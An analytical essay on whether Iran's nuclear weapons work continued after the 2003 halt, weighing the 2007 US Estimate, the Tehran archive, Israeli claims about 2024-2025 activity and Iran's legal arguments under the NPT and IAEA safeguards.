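Senior American officials continued to endorse the Estimate. In January 2010 Ronald Burgess, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that its main conclusions still held and that he had seen no sign of a decision to build a weapon. He added that "we don't know what we don't know." The next month Dennis Blair, by then the director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran was keeping its option open by developing capabilities that brought it closer to a weapon, though he did not know whether it would eventually decide to build one. In July the State Department wrote that Iran's leaders had ordered a halt to weapon work in fall 2003. Blair's successor, James Clapper, gave Congress nearly the same assessment as Blair in March 2011 and January 2012.

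Repetition alone proves little, since these officials may all have relied on the same evidence, but the agencies had learned more in the meantime. Iran's secret construction at Fordow had come to light in September 2009, and the United States had heard from more Iranian defectors. Greg Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, argued that clear proof of a decision to build a weapon would have changed the officials' wording. Fingar's retrospective *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, written twelve years after the Estimate, reports that the agencies had reexamined and supplemented the evidence several times and confirmed the main findings. Fingar was defending his own work, but officials in two administrations had also stood by it.

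Thielmann thought the agencies would probably acknowledge in their next formal update that Iran was still doing some research on nuclear weapons, but keep their judgment about the 2003 halt.

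## The view that the weapons effort continued after 2003

Calling 2003 a halt may be misleading if some weapons research continued afterward. Israel's government and several American analysts argue that Iran's leaders reorganized the Amad Plan, their structured weapons project, instead of ending it. In their view, Iran kept the team and its records, moved research that could be explained as civilian into universities, and hid the rest in a smaller effort. The fullest version of this argument comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by the physicist David Albright, and relies heavily on documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

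### The Tehran archive

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the operation on 30 April 2018. The agents had removed about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials estimated to be a fifth of the collection. Israel gave full copies to the IAEA, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, and showed selected parts to researchers and journalists.

In January 2019, a Harvard group traveled to Israel for a briefing on the archive, which Iran calls a fabrication. In their report, *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they saw copies and a few originals chosen by Israeli officials, and that none of them read Farsi or was an expert in authenticating documents. They could not rule out that the rest of the archive held innocent explanations for some of the work. They still found a convincing case that the archive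 was real, because it was so detailed and fitted the public record so well.

The documents describe a plan to make five weapons of 10 kilotons each and to prepare an underground test. According to the Israeli briefers, Iran had settled on a bomb design by the time of the halt and was preparing to manufacture it. Workers had dug a tunnel at Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran, where engineers would cast and machine uranium parts. The engineers practiced with tungsten, apparently because uranium would have left traces. More than a dozen foreign experts had helped. Iran mainly lacked bomb material, since it had hardly any centrifuges running.

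At least one document indicates that a committee approved the decision to build weapons. It does not list the members, but at the time they included President Khatami, Hassan Rouhani and Ali Shamkhani. If the document is genuine, it is hard to accept Nicoullaud's guess that the extent of the work surprised Iran's leaders in 2003. A team that had already finished most of its design work by then could shrink a great deal afterward and still leave Iran much closer to a bomb than the team's size would suggest.

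### The plans of autumn 2003

The archive's most important documents for this argument concern Project 110, the part of the Amad Plan responsible for the warhead. *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, describes eight meetings that the project's technical committee held in August and September 2003, after new instructions from the defense minister. The members sorted their work into overt and covert parts. Overt work was anything they could explain as part of something else. One participant said that neutron research had to stay hidden because they had no excuse for it. A Defense Ministry official, Mohammad-Mehdi Hadavi, assured the others that "the amount of personnel in the overt and covert parts will not decrease."

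The plan from these meetings assigned the overt research to university centers. The centers would have no formal tie to Project 110, but the project's head would have a say in who ran them. The covert part would aim for "completion of the existing timetable of building nuclear weapons". Its staff would begin with work that left no radioactive traces, postpone the rest, and keep everything easy to move. The plan listed three products: a device for a static test, a version that would fit a missile, and a Shahab-3 warhead containing that version.

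On 25 October 2003, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who ran the Amad Plan, wrote that the general aim was "to announce the closure of Project Amad" while special activities continued as scientific development. Four days earlier, Iran had agreed with three European governments to suspend enrichment.

These papers are strong evidence of what the project's managers intended in late 2003. A translator working for Albright's institute checked the plan against the Farsi, but Israel supplied the minutes only in its own translation. Arnold and colleagues also conclude that the managers meant to keep filling technical gaps, but they drew on the same archive and the same briefers. They could not tell whether technical experts made this decision alone or Iran's highest leaders approved it. The plan also does not show how much of the work Iran later did.

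Two documents from outside the archive bear on whether the weapons effort continued after 2003. The Times of London published both in 2009. The first, which the newspaper obtained from intelligence sources, is a December 2005 memorandum from Fakhrizadeh to the heads of 12 departments in the organization that succeeded the Amad Plan. The second, reportedly from 2007, is a four-year plan for "special neutron-related activities". It proposes using mobile laboratories, substituting a material that would avoid uranium contamination, and rehiring people who had worked on earlier calculations.

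All of this closely resembles the 2003 scheme. The 2007 paper never mentions a weapon, but Albright and colleagues infer from the technical details that it concerns the neutron source for one. If the paper is genuine, it is the best public evidence that covert weapon research was still planned four years after the halt, although it too mostly describes work its writers hoped to do.

### Fakhrizadeh and SPND

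The institutions changed names several times while Fakhrizadeh stayed in charge. In late 2003 and early 2004 Iran demolished the Physics Research Center in Tehran, where the weapons effort had begun, and later built a sports complex on the site. According to information the IAEA received from member states, Fakhrizadeh then led an organization called SADAT, moved to Malek Ashtar University in 2008, and by February 2011 headed the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Farsi initials, SPND. SPND belongs to Iran's Defense Ministry.

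Israeli officials told the Harvard group that about 70 percent of the Amad Plan's staff had transferred to SPND, a figure that came from Israeli intelligence rather than the archive. A captured list of SPND officials offers some support, because it includes Hadavi and others who appear in the Amad records. One of them, the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, is in a photograph of an X-ray test at Parchin in the early 2000s.

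Iran kept materials and records from the old program, as well as people. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) cites the agency's conclusion that Iran stored nuclear material or equipment from the program at Turquz-Abad, in Tehran, from 2009 to 2018. According to Israeli officials, Iran began to collect and index the weapon records in 2015 and 2016, as it concluded the nuclear deal and began to carry it out. It put the binders in shipping containers on flatbed trailers, ready to be driven away.

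SPND does other work too, so employment there does not show that someone was building a bomb. *Operation "Rising Lion" and the Iranian nuclear program and ballistic missiles threat* (2025), Israel's paper for the UN-linked Conference on Disarmament, describes SPND laboratories at the Mojdeh site as serving both nuclear and conventional weapons projects. Israeli intelligence regards some of SPND's civilian research as cover, including work on lasers and Covid-19 vaccines.

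Israel assassinated Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 and killed many of his former colleagues during the June 2025 war. Its military named eleven nuclear scientists among the dead, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* puts the total at almost 20. Israel evidently believed that the team's knowledge was among the most valuable parts of the program.

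### The origin of Fordow

The claim that Fordow began as a weapons project has better physical evidence than most of the case for a continued weapons effort. In *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019) identify Fordow as an Amad project code-named Al Ghadir. Support buildings in an archive photograph match those in satellite images of the site, and tunnel drawings match its entrances. A 2002 schedule lists construction of an enrichment plant from September 2001 to March 2004.

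Iran told the IAEA that it started the plant in 2007, in tunnels the military had already dug, so June 2004 images of tunnel entrances are compatible with its account. The evidence tying the early tunnels to enrichment comes from the archive. In an undated draft agreement, which Israeli officials place in about 2001, Iran's civilian atomic agency transfers to the Defense Ministry the task of enriching uranium from 3 percent to over 90 percent. Another document gives the plant's planned output as 45 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium hexafluoride a year. That contains about 30 kilograms of uranium, enough for one or two bombs.

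The archive does not cover what happened to the plant after 2003. Satellite images show little progress between June 2004 and March 2005, then faster construction. At some point the military handed the site to the civilian agency, which kept it secret until September 2009.

When inspectors arrived that October, they found two halls prepared for centrifuges. The piping in one was suited to making reactor fuel, as Iran had declared. In the other, workers were tearing out all the piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the machines. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens to heat the uranium.

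Several inspectors, some of them centrifuge experts, suspected another reason, that Iran was hurriedly converting a hall meant for weapon-grade uranium into one that could pass as civilian. Highly enriched uranium has to go into small containers, because too much in one place could start an accidental chain reaction. A plant fed with natural uranium uses much larger containers and needs more room for them.

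One piece of evidence against this view is a drawing, reportedly from 2007, that an IAEA member state has obtained. It shows Fordow laid out for low-enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran prepared the drawing as a cover story, or that it had two designs and had chosen the military one. Either could be true, but an analyst could use the same reasoning to dismiss almost any drawing of a civilian plant. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone accepts the inspectors' conclusion.

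Even a plant designed to make weapon-grade uranium would have needed low-enriched uranium to start from, and inspectors were monitoring Iran's only known source, at Natanz. Albright and colleagues consider whether Iran secretly obtained some from abroad, or intended to use Fordow only in a breakout, with uranium diverted from Natanz. In the second case, Fordow would have been a secret plant kept available for a decision that Iran's leaders had not yet made, which is still well beyond what a civilian fuel program needs.

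### Taleghan 2 and the claims of 2024 and 2025

By March 2024, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American and Israeli sources had reportedly found that Iran was doing new computer modeling and experiments relevant to a bomb. The experiments included multi-point detonation tests, production of plastic explosives and neutron trials. That September, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Renewed Activity at the Sanjarian Amad Site* drew attention to another site where Amad engineers had worked with explosives.

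On 25 October 2024 Israel bombed a building at Parchin called Taleghan 2. During the Amad Plan, the building had housed a chamber for explosives tests and a flash X-ray machine for imaging the inside of a detonation. Iran reportedly tested a small version of its "shock wave generator" there in 2003. The generator is a shell with channels of plastic explosive that carry a detonation from one point to many points on the bomb's main charge at the same moment. The explosive has to be very pure because the timing must be accurate to nanoseconds.

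According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* (2024), the building looked abandoned for several years after Iran stripped the site between 2011 and 2015. Satellite images then show a vehicle visiting from 2021 and new equipment stacked outside. The news site Axios, citing officials, reported that the building was an active weapons research facility, and an unnamed Western government gave the institute a similar account. The institute thought Taleghan 2 probably held equipment for making the plastic explosive, but could not tell whether anyone had used the equipment there.

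Such explosives have ordinary military uses. The institute argues that context and intention decide whether the work is nuclear, and that in Iran's case the facts indicate a weapon. Iran's history at the site makes this a reasonable suspicion. But if analysts must rely on a belief about Iran's intentions to classify the work as nuclear, the work adds little evidence of those intentions. Analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq in 2002.

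Iran quickly covered the ruins and put up screens around them. In late 2025 it rebuilt on the site. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* identified what might be a new test chamber there. The Institute (2026) found that by January 2026 Iran had encased the building in concrete and added anti-aircraft guns. Israel said it struck the compound again that March (AFP, *Israel army says struck site it claims Iran used*, 2026).

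Crissy (2026) reported in *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site* that further repairs were under way by July. The concrete and guns show that Iran values the building. Outlook India's *Is Iran Rebuilding Its Nuclear Programme After US Strikes* (2026) points out that images of the repairs cannot show what Iran will use it for.

Israel made its broadest claims when it went to war in June 2025. Ynetnews' *Inside Israel's strike* (2025) reported that the Israeli military published graphics, documents from the 2018 archive and a video about IAEA findings. Israel shared further material with allied governments. The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* describes that material based on a single unnamed source's account, and the newspaper had not seen the material itself.

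According to this dossier, Fakhrizadeh's scientists formed a secret "Special Progress Group" in about 2019 to make weaponization much faster if Ali Khamenei ever ordered a bomb. The group supposedly sped up its research in late 2024, after Israel had battered Iran's air defenses and its allies Hamas and Hezbollah. The dossier also alleged that scientists had hidden some nuclear material from inspectors and were about to meet the commanders of Iran's missile force, apparently to plan how to fit a warhead. Albright told The Economist that Western intelligence agencies generally accepted most of the dossier, but that the claims about the hidden material and the meeting were new to him.

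Israel's September 2025 paper for the Conference on Disarmament repeated the claims about neutron sources, multi-point detonation and modeling, and added one about metallurgy. Israel said that equipment at SPND's Shahid Meithami center could, "with modifications", help to make the core of a bomb. It attached no documents or images. The equipment is also dual-use, since it would need modifications for weapons work.

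Even Albright's institute raised doubts about a similar claim the following year. In March 2026 Israel said it had destroyed Minzadehei, a secret weapons development site near Tehran. The institute noted that Israel had not said which component Iran was developing there, and that the building Israel outlined in a video showed no visible damage. The Jerusalem Post (2026) then backed the claim, citing unnamed Israeli sources.

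### Intent to build, or an option kept ready

The public evidence becomes thinner as the alleged activity becomes more recent.

| Alleged activity | Date | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to divide warhead work into overt and covert parts | August to October 2003 | Archive documents, some only in Israeli translation |
| Covert neutron research | 2007 | A leaked plan for future work |
| Secret construction at Fordow | About 2002 to 2009 | Archive drawings, satellite images, accounts of what inspectors saw |
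| Keeping staff, equipment and records | 2003 to 2018 | A captured staff list, IAEA findings, the archive itself |
| Special Progress Group | From about 2019 | Israeli slides and a press account of the dossier |
| Modeling, detonation and neutron tests | By March 2024 | Reports from unnamed American and Israeli sources |
| Explosives work at Taleghan 2 | Before October 2024 | Images of activity outside; unnamed officials on its purpose |
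| Hidden material and planned missile meeting | Late 2024 to June 2025 | One unnamed source describing the dossier |

Most of the archive predates 2004, and few of its documents are later than the mid-2000s. The IAEA reported in 2015 that it had no credible evidence of work on a nuclear explosive after 2009. The public case for the following decade rests mainly on who worked for SPND and what Iran kept in storage, and includes little about experiments. The claims about 2024 and 2025 may well be true, and intelligence agencies have good reasons to protect recent sources, but outsiders cannot check these claims as they can check a tunnel drawing.

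Keeping a team together is weak evidence of a decision to build. A hedger would do it too, because experienced people take longer to replace than any other part of a weapons program. Even a government that had given up on the bomb might keep its weapon designers employed so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad, as other governments feared unemployed Soviet nuclear scientists would do after the Soviet Union collapsed. The careful storage of the records is stronger evidence of intent, since a government that had renounced weapons for good would have little use for such records. Arnold and colleagues take it as a sign that Iran wanted at least to keep the option of returning to weapon work.

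The 2003 plan goes further than hedging. Its managers wrote of completing an existing timetable for building weapons, which suggests they expected to finish. But by Israel's own account, the later group was meant to prepare for an order that Khamenei had not given, which is close to a definition of hedging, although a very active kind. If both descriptions are right, Iran moved from a delayed weapons program to an option to build weapons, which it kept improving, and nobody outside can date the change.

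Whether Iran's leader has authorized a weapon may not matter much to a country within missile range. Just Security's *Why war why now* reports that the American debate in June 2025 was partly about how important Khamenei's authorization was if Iran could build a weapon quickly once he gave it. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reports that his son and successor, Mojtaba, is more interested in a weapon.

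It is also uncertain how quickly Iran could have built a bomb. In February 2025, the Washington-based Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) judged that Iran probably knew how to make one but was not confident that every component would work. It cited Albright's estimate that Iran might detonate a crude device within six months of starting. A team that had worked steadily toward a weapon for two decades would presumably have solved more of these problems, so the estimate better fits a smaller or intermittent effort.

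### The quarrel with the 2007 Estimate

Albright and colleagues say the American agencies were wrong both about the halt and about its lasting until mid-2007. They add that there is no evidence the program ever fully stopped. That last argument is weak, because a lack of evidence for a complete halt does not show that work continued. Albright and colleagues themselves criticize supporters of the 2015 deal for treating a lack of evidence of weapon work as evidence that there was none.

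Some of the disagreement is about words. Both sides accept that Iran stopped preparing to manufacture weapons in late 2003 and that any later work was smaller in scale. Albright and his colleagues call this a program that continued in another form, though someone else could reasonably call it a halt after which some research continued.

Part of the dispute is factual, however, because the Estimate's definition of a weapons program set no minimum size. If Fakhrizadeh's staff carried out the covert neutron research described in the 2007 plan, weaponization work had resumed or never stopped. Fordow conflicts more clearly with the agencies' findings. They judged that Iran had probably halted its secret enrichment work, yet construction in the tunnels sped up after March 2005. If the archive correctly describes the tunnels' purpose, work there paused for a year or so at most.

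American and allied intelligence had known about the site for years but could not agree on its purpose, and the allies became confident that it was an enrichment plant only in early 2009. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had doubted that the halt was complete, and their doubts have held up better than the Estimate's opening sentence.

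## Iran's account of a lawful, peaceful program

Iran denies that it ever had a nuclear weapons program. Its diplomats in Vienna make this case in notes that the IAEA circulates to its member states. On 3 June 2025, ten days before Israel attacked, they answered a report by Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, on uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. Their reply combines legal arguments, some of them strong, with factual claims that are harder to accept.

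### The case in Iran's notes

The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* (2025), from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, states that Iran has declared all its nuclear material and activities and that the IAEA has verified them. It also points to how closely the agency was monitoring Iran. In 2024 the IAEA carried out 682 inspections in the 32 countries that had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force, and 493 of those inspections were in Iran. A year after the note, Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told its board that inspectors had never reported the diversion of "even ONE gram", and he called diversion the only technical reason for legitimate concern (*Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*, 2026).

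Iran argues that no IAEA rule limits the level of enrichment and that the only restriction is on diverting material to weapons. In its view, Grossi therefore had no right to call a lawful activity a serious concern. The diplomats say that enriching to 60 percent meets the technical needs of peaceful work "on a developmental scale", but they don't say what that work is.

Iran rejects the evidence about undeclared sites as the work of an enemy, Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has killed Iranian scientists and supplied much of the information behind Grossi's report. Iran calls the documents fabricated and says photographs of alleged neutron detectors prove nothing. It also gives an innocent explanation for each site. It says Varamin was a sodium sulfate plant that closed in 2004 because it was uneconomic, and Turquz-Abad was a district of warehouses for detergents,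 food, tires and scrap. At Marivan, according to Iran, people worked a mine and disposed of old munitions.

None of this explains why inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin and Turquz-Abad. Iran says it investigated thoroughly, found no source, and concluded that sabotage was the most probable cause. The diplomats added that Iran's security services had recently found further clues and had shown some of them to the agency's head of safeguards on 28 May 2025.

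Finally, Iran argues that the agency should not have reopened these questions, because the board closed the file on Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015.

### The decree against nuclear weapons

Iran's diplomats also cite a religious decree, or fatwa, by Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader whom the United States and Israel killed in February 2026. Its exact scope has never been clear. In August 2005 Iran told the IAEA's board that Khamenei had forbidden the production, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons. The text Iranian officials have cited most often is his April 2010 message to a disarmament conference in Tehran, in which he called the use of nuclear weapons *haram*, or religiously forbidden.

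The June 2025 note has the same ambiguity. In it, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna writes that Iran rejects acquiring, producing, stockpiling or using nuclear weapons and that the decree reinforces this. But the passage it quotes from Grossi's report in Iran's favor only takes note of Iranian statements that *using* nuclear weapons is incompatible with Islamic law. A ban on use alone would let Iran build and store a bomb. Even the broadest ban would not forbid enrichment to 60 percent, so it is compatible with hedging.

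A fatwa is a jurist's opinion, which he can revise and other jurists can reject. Khamenei's carried unusual weight because he also commanded the armed forces and made the final decisions on nuclear policy. It was therefore reasonable evidence of the policy he wanted the world to think he had, and perhaps of his actual policy. But he had been supreme leader since 1989, so if the IAEA is right about the Amad Plan, Iran's Defense Ministry worked on a nuclear weapon for years under his rule before he forbade it.

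Iranian officials disagreed about the decree's standing after his death. In July 2026 the state broadcaster Press TV was still praising it in *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026). Najafi did not mention it in his speeches to the IAEA's board in June and September. On 22 November Mohammad Jafar Asadi, deputy commander of Iran's central military headquarters, said that religious rulings on making a bomb could change with circumstances. He added that he was not a jurist and that the decision belonged to the clergy, according to the Egyptian news report *مسؤول عسكري إيراني يلمح إلى إمكانية تغيُّر فتوى صناعة السلاح النووي* (Vetogate, 2026).

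Two weeks later, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, went further, telling the American commentator Tucker Carlson in an interview broadcast on 7 December that Khamenei's decree no longer existed. Akila News (2026), an Indian news site, reports that he also said an agreement with Washington could still ensure that Iran never developed a weapon. He may have been bargaining, and his remark does not show that anyone has decided to build a bomb, but it removes an argument that Iran's diplomats had used eighteen months earlier.

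### What counts as manufacturing a weapon

Without the decree, Iran's main standing promise is Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it may not "manufacture or otherwise acquire" a nuclear weapon. The treaty does not define "manufacture", and whether a state can lawfully hedge depends largely on what that word means.

The omission was deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union largely settled Articles I and II between them, while Washington also had to satisfy its allies, according to *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025). During the talks, other governments asked American negotiators what "manufacture" would cover. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate their answer in July 1968, and the Congressional Research Service reprints it in full. The Americans thought it impossible to write a definition that would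 fit every case, so they offered some general observations:

- Facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance".
- Building an experimental or prototype device would count as manufacture, and so would producing components that could only be relevant to such a device.
- Enriching uranium or stockpiling it for a peaceful program would not in itself break Article II, as long as it was under safeguards.
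- Safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle whether an activity complied with the treaty.

In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), the physicist James Acton writes that the negotiators eventually agreed on these criteria after considerable debate. He cites the arms control historian Jozef Goldblat, who judged that nobody has challenged them. Acton reads Foster as allowing almost anything short of building a bomb if it was under safeguards and had a peaceful purpose. He adds that the purpose is impossible to determine in practice, and that one paragraph of Senate testimony hardly settles the law.

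The US State Department took a much broader view in 2005, arguing that a judgment about Article II must consider "the totality of the facts", including why a state was doing the work. Its warning signs included undeclared facilities, front companies, excessive security, systematic deception of inspectors, and a program that made little sense unless it was for weapons. On that basis it concluded that Iran was violating Article II. It called the underlying issues unresolved in 2010 and reported them resolved in 2016.

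Christopher Ford, who had worked on treaty compliance at the State Department, considered the meaning of "manufacture" central to any such judgment. In *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis* (New Paradigms Forum), he compared the 2010 report unfavorably with the long 2005 discussion of the word.

Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, is the best-known defender of Iran's legal position. On his blog, Arms Control Law, he called the allegations of weapon work "insubstantial, and irrelevant" to Iran's legal obligations. They can be irrelevant only if "manufacture" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty means roughly the physical making of a weapon, which would exclude years of design, modeling and explosives tests. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons gives this reading some support. Its parties promised not to "develop" such weapons as well as not to produce them, and the drafters of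 the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have used the same word.

| Activity | Narrow reading | Foster's criteria | State Department, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment under safeguards | Lawful | Lawful if for a peaceful program | Depends on the whole pattern |
| Computer models of a bomb | Lawful | Not mentioned; a weapons purpose would count against it | A breach if the purpose is a weapon |
| Tests of dual-use explosives | Lawful | Depends on purpose | Depends on purpose |
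| Making a part useful only in a nuclear device | Arguable | A breach, even without nuclear material | A breach |
| Building a prototype | A breach | A breach | A breach |

Foster's criteria are the best guide of the three, because the governments negotiating the treaty had asked for them and could have objected. The Washington Examiner's *Can the NPT survive the US war on Iran?* points out that Iran ratified the treaty without reservations and never disputed the American interpretation. Iran's silence is weak evidence that it agreed, but it has good reason to like these criteria, since they clearly protect enrichment under safeguards.

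The Amad Plan's papers also count against Iran's account. In them, the plan's managers wrote about completing a timetable for building weapons. If the papers are genuine, the work was plainly meant to produce weapons, and making any part usable only in a bomb would have violated Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whether or not the part contained uranium.

Hedging with enrichment plants is easier to defend under the criteria. If a government wants the option of a bomb but has not decided to build one, its purpose is not clearly "the acquisition of a nuclear explosive device." But its program is not purely peaceful either, and Foster did not discuss mixed motives. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts, including the verification specialist Andreas Persbo, do not accept that a state's apparent intentions can determine whether it has violated Article II.

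### The agency's authority over work without nuclear material

A state might break Article II through work that inspectors have no power to examine. Joyner's *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Legal Mandate of the IAEA* (Jurist, 2011) starts from the opening articles of Iran's safeguards agreement, in which Iran accepted safeguards on its nuclear material for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that none of it goes to weapons. A computer model of a warhead contains no nuclear material, so it is hard to see how the agency could claim a general right to inspect it.

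Joyner went further in a published debate in 2012. According to his opponent's summary, he held that the IAEA need only establish that Iran had not diverted its *declared* material, and that searching for undeclared material exceeded the agency's powers. The agency's directors general have cited past board decisions to show that the agreement also requires them to check for undeclared activities. Joyner replied, in Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013), that such decisions have no legal authority to define the agency's mandate.

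Ford (2012), in *“All” materials means all materials*, dismissed Joyner's argument as "a poor argument easily dispensed with" and said Persbo had already answered it. Iran accepted safeguards on "all" nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the text does not limit this to material Iran chose to report. Ford's argument is stronger, because on Joyner's reading a state could avoid inspection of its uranium by not reporting it, and governments would have had little reason to accept such a system.

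But Ford's argument is about undeclared uranium and does not apply to work that uses no uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, told the board in February 2006 that the agency's legal authority to pursue possible weapons work was limited "absent some nexus to nuclear material." He could still ask for a special inspection if he found a state's explanations inadequate. If the state refused, the board could declare access "essential and urgent" and eventually turn to the Security Council. The Congressional Research Service expects the board to be more willing to approve a request for a special inspection when the site is more closely connected to nuclear material.

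The UN Security Council supplied a stronger basis in June 2010. Resolution 1929 required Iran to cooperate on the possible military dimensions of its program and to give inspectors access to any sites, equipment, people and documents they asked for, as the IAEA (2015) recalled in its final assessment. Joyner objects in *IAEA Legal Standards* (Joyner and Ford) that one international organization cannot enlarge another's authority "by fiat". That may be true of the IAEA's powers under its own agreements, but the council could bind Iran directly, because the UN Charter requires members to carry out the council's decisions and places this duty above their other treaties.

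From 2010 until the nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, Iran had to answer questions about weapon work even if the work involved no uranium. The UN Security Council resolutions that required this came back into force in September 2025 if the disputed European use of snapback was valid.

### What the board closed in 2015

When Iran and six powers concluded the nuclear deal in July 2015, Iran and the IAEA also agreed on a "road-map" for settling the questions about past weapon work by the end of the year. Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, delivered his final assessment on 2 December. On 15 December, all 35 members of the board supported a resolution, published as the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015).

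The board noted that Iran and the agency had carried out the road map's activities on schedule and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". It also agreed to end 12 earlier resolutions, including the September 2005 finding of noncompliance, once Iran had taken its first steps under the deal. Iran can fairly say that the board gave up its outstanding demands about the past.

The board noted Amano's report without declaring Iran innocent. The report concluded that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and done some such work afterward. Amano told the members that he could not "reconstruct all the details" of what Iran had done, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear agency formally ends probe of Iran* (2015). Najafi, who was already Iran's ambassador, denied any weapon work at the same meeting. Iran thus relies on the closure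 of an inquiry whose main conclusion it rejects, as Najafi did in 2026 when he complained that the agency was overruling its own final assessment.

The board also reaffirmed that Iran must cooperate fully under its safeguards agreement and asked the director general to report at any time if he had reasonable grounds for concern. It planned to keep Iran on its agenda for up to ten more years.

Iran and the United States interpreted the Vienna resolution differently. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said it "shows the peaceful nature of Iran's nuclear program", as quoted in The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran’s Past Nuclear Work*. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, said that closing the item would "in no way preclude" the agency from investigating if it had reason to suspect covert work, according to a news report reproduced by Human Rights Voices. The resolution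 closed the agenda item without ruling on Iran's denials, which suited both Iran and the six powers. The powers wanted to get on with the deal, and a longer dispute over the past would have delayed it.

The dispute resumed after Israel took the Tehran archive in 2018 and inspectors found uranium at undeclared sites. Iran reads the closure as covering every allegation about its past. The wording supports the agency's narrower reading, because the board tied the road map's "past and present outstanding issues" to the list in Amano's November 2011 report. The uranium particles raise a separate question about nuclear material, which safeguards would require Iran to answer even if nobody had accused it of designing a bomb.

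Iran has a stronger case about Marivan and Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran that inspectors had examined years earlier. Grossi's 2025 report discussed both at length, although the agency no longer treated either as an outstanding issue. Iran complained that he had also raised new allegations about Lavisan-Shian without first discussing them with Iran. If so, the procedure was unfair, but the board had not promised in 2015 to ignore new information.

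### Checking the account against the record

Iran is right that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor its safeguards agreement sets a limit on enrichment. Its diplomats go too far when they add that nothing under IAEA monitoring can be a cause for concern, because under Foster's criteria safeguards were only helpful evidence of compliance. They also leave out the Security Council's orders to suspend enrichment, which bound Iran from 2006 to 2016.

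The claim about diversion is accurate, but it covers only the material Iran has declared. In its report for 2024, the agency concluded that this material had remained in peaceful activities. It has never reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran is in peaceful use. The accounts that inspectors check for diversion do not include uranium that a state never reported.

The agency's board can also act without proof of diversion. In September 2026, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States introduced another resolution (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) objected that a finding of noncompliance requires credible evidence of a breach, and that Grossi had never reported that Iran diverted material. But a state can breach its agreement by failing to report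 or to cooperate, and both of the board's findings against Iran rested on such failures.

Iran's statement that it "did not and does not have any undeclared nuclear activities or materials" is false about the past. It had failed to report the uranium imports, enrichment tests and plutonium separation that led to the board's 2005 finding. ElBaradei, who documented these breaches in 2003, later reported that Iran had corrected them. Iran could therefore argue that it had since disclosed these activities, which would be more defensible than denying that there was anything to declare. It is less certain whether the failures also broke the treaty. The Congressional Research Service says they appear to violate Article III. *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013), a post on Joyner's blog Arms Control Law, argues that the treaty obliges a state only to conclude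 a safeguards agreement, so breaking that agreement is a separate matter.

Doubts about Iran's accounts continued after 2003. In March 2022 inspectors measured uranium that Iran had moved from a Tehran laboratory and dissolved at its conversion plant, and the amount did not match Iran's declaration. Iran submitted corrected figures in February 2024, which satisfied the IAEA but implied that Iran had underreported the laboratory's uranium two decades earlier. That October Iran withdrew the correction. Its diplomats now say there was never any imbalance, because the material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. A seal shows only that nobody has removed material since inspectors attached it, so Iran could still have failed to declare some beforehand.

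Iran's explanation for the current lack of inspections is partly sound. Najafi argues that war has made safeguards impossible to carry out, citing the rules on impossibility and fundamentally changed circumstances in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. No inspector can safely enter a building that may be bombed again, and the IAEA did withdraw its staff in June 2025. But Najafi also told the board that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, although Iran had adopted a law on 2 July 2025 suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The IAEA has also asked for a written report on the material at the bombed sites, and Iran could provide at least its own records and estimates without letting anyone in.

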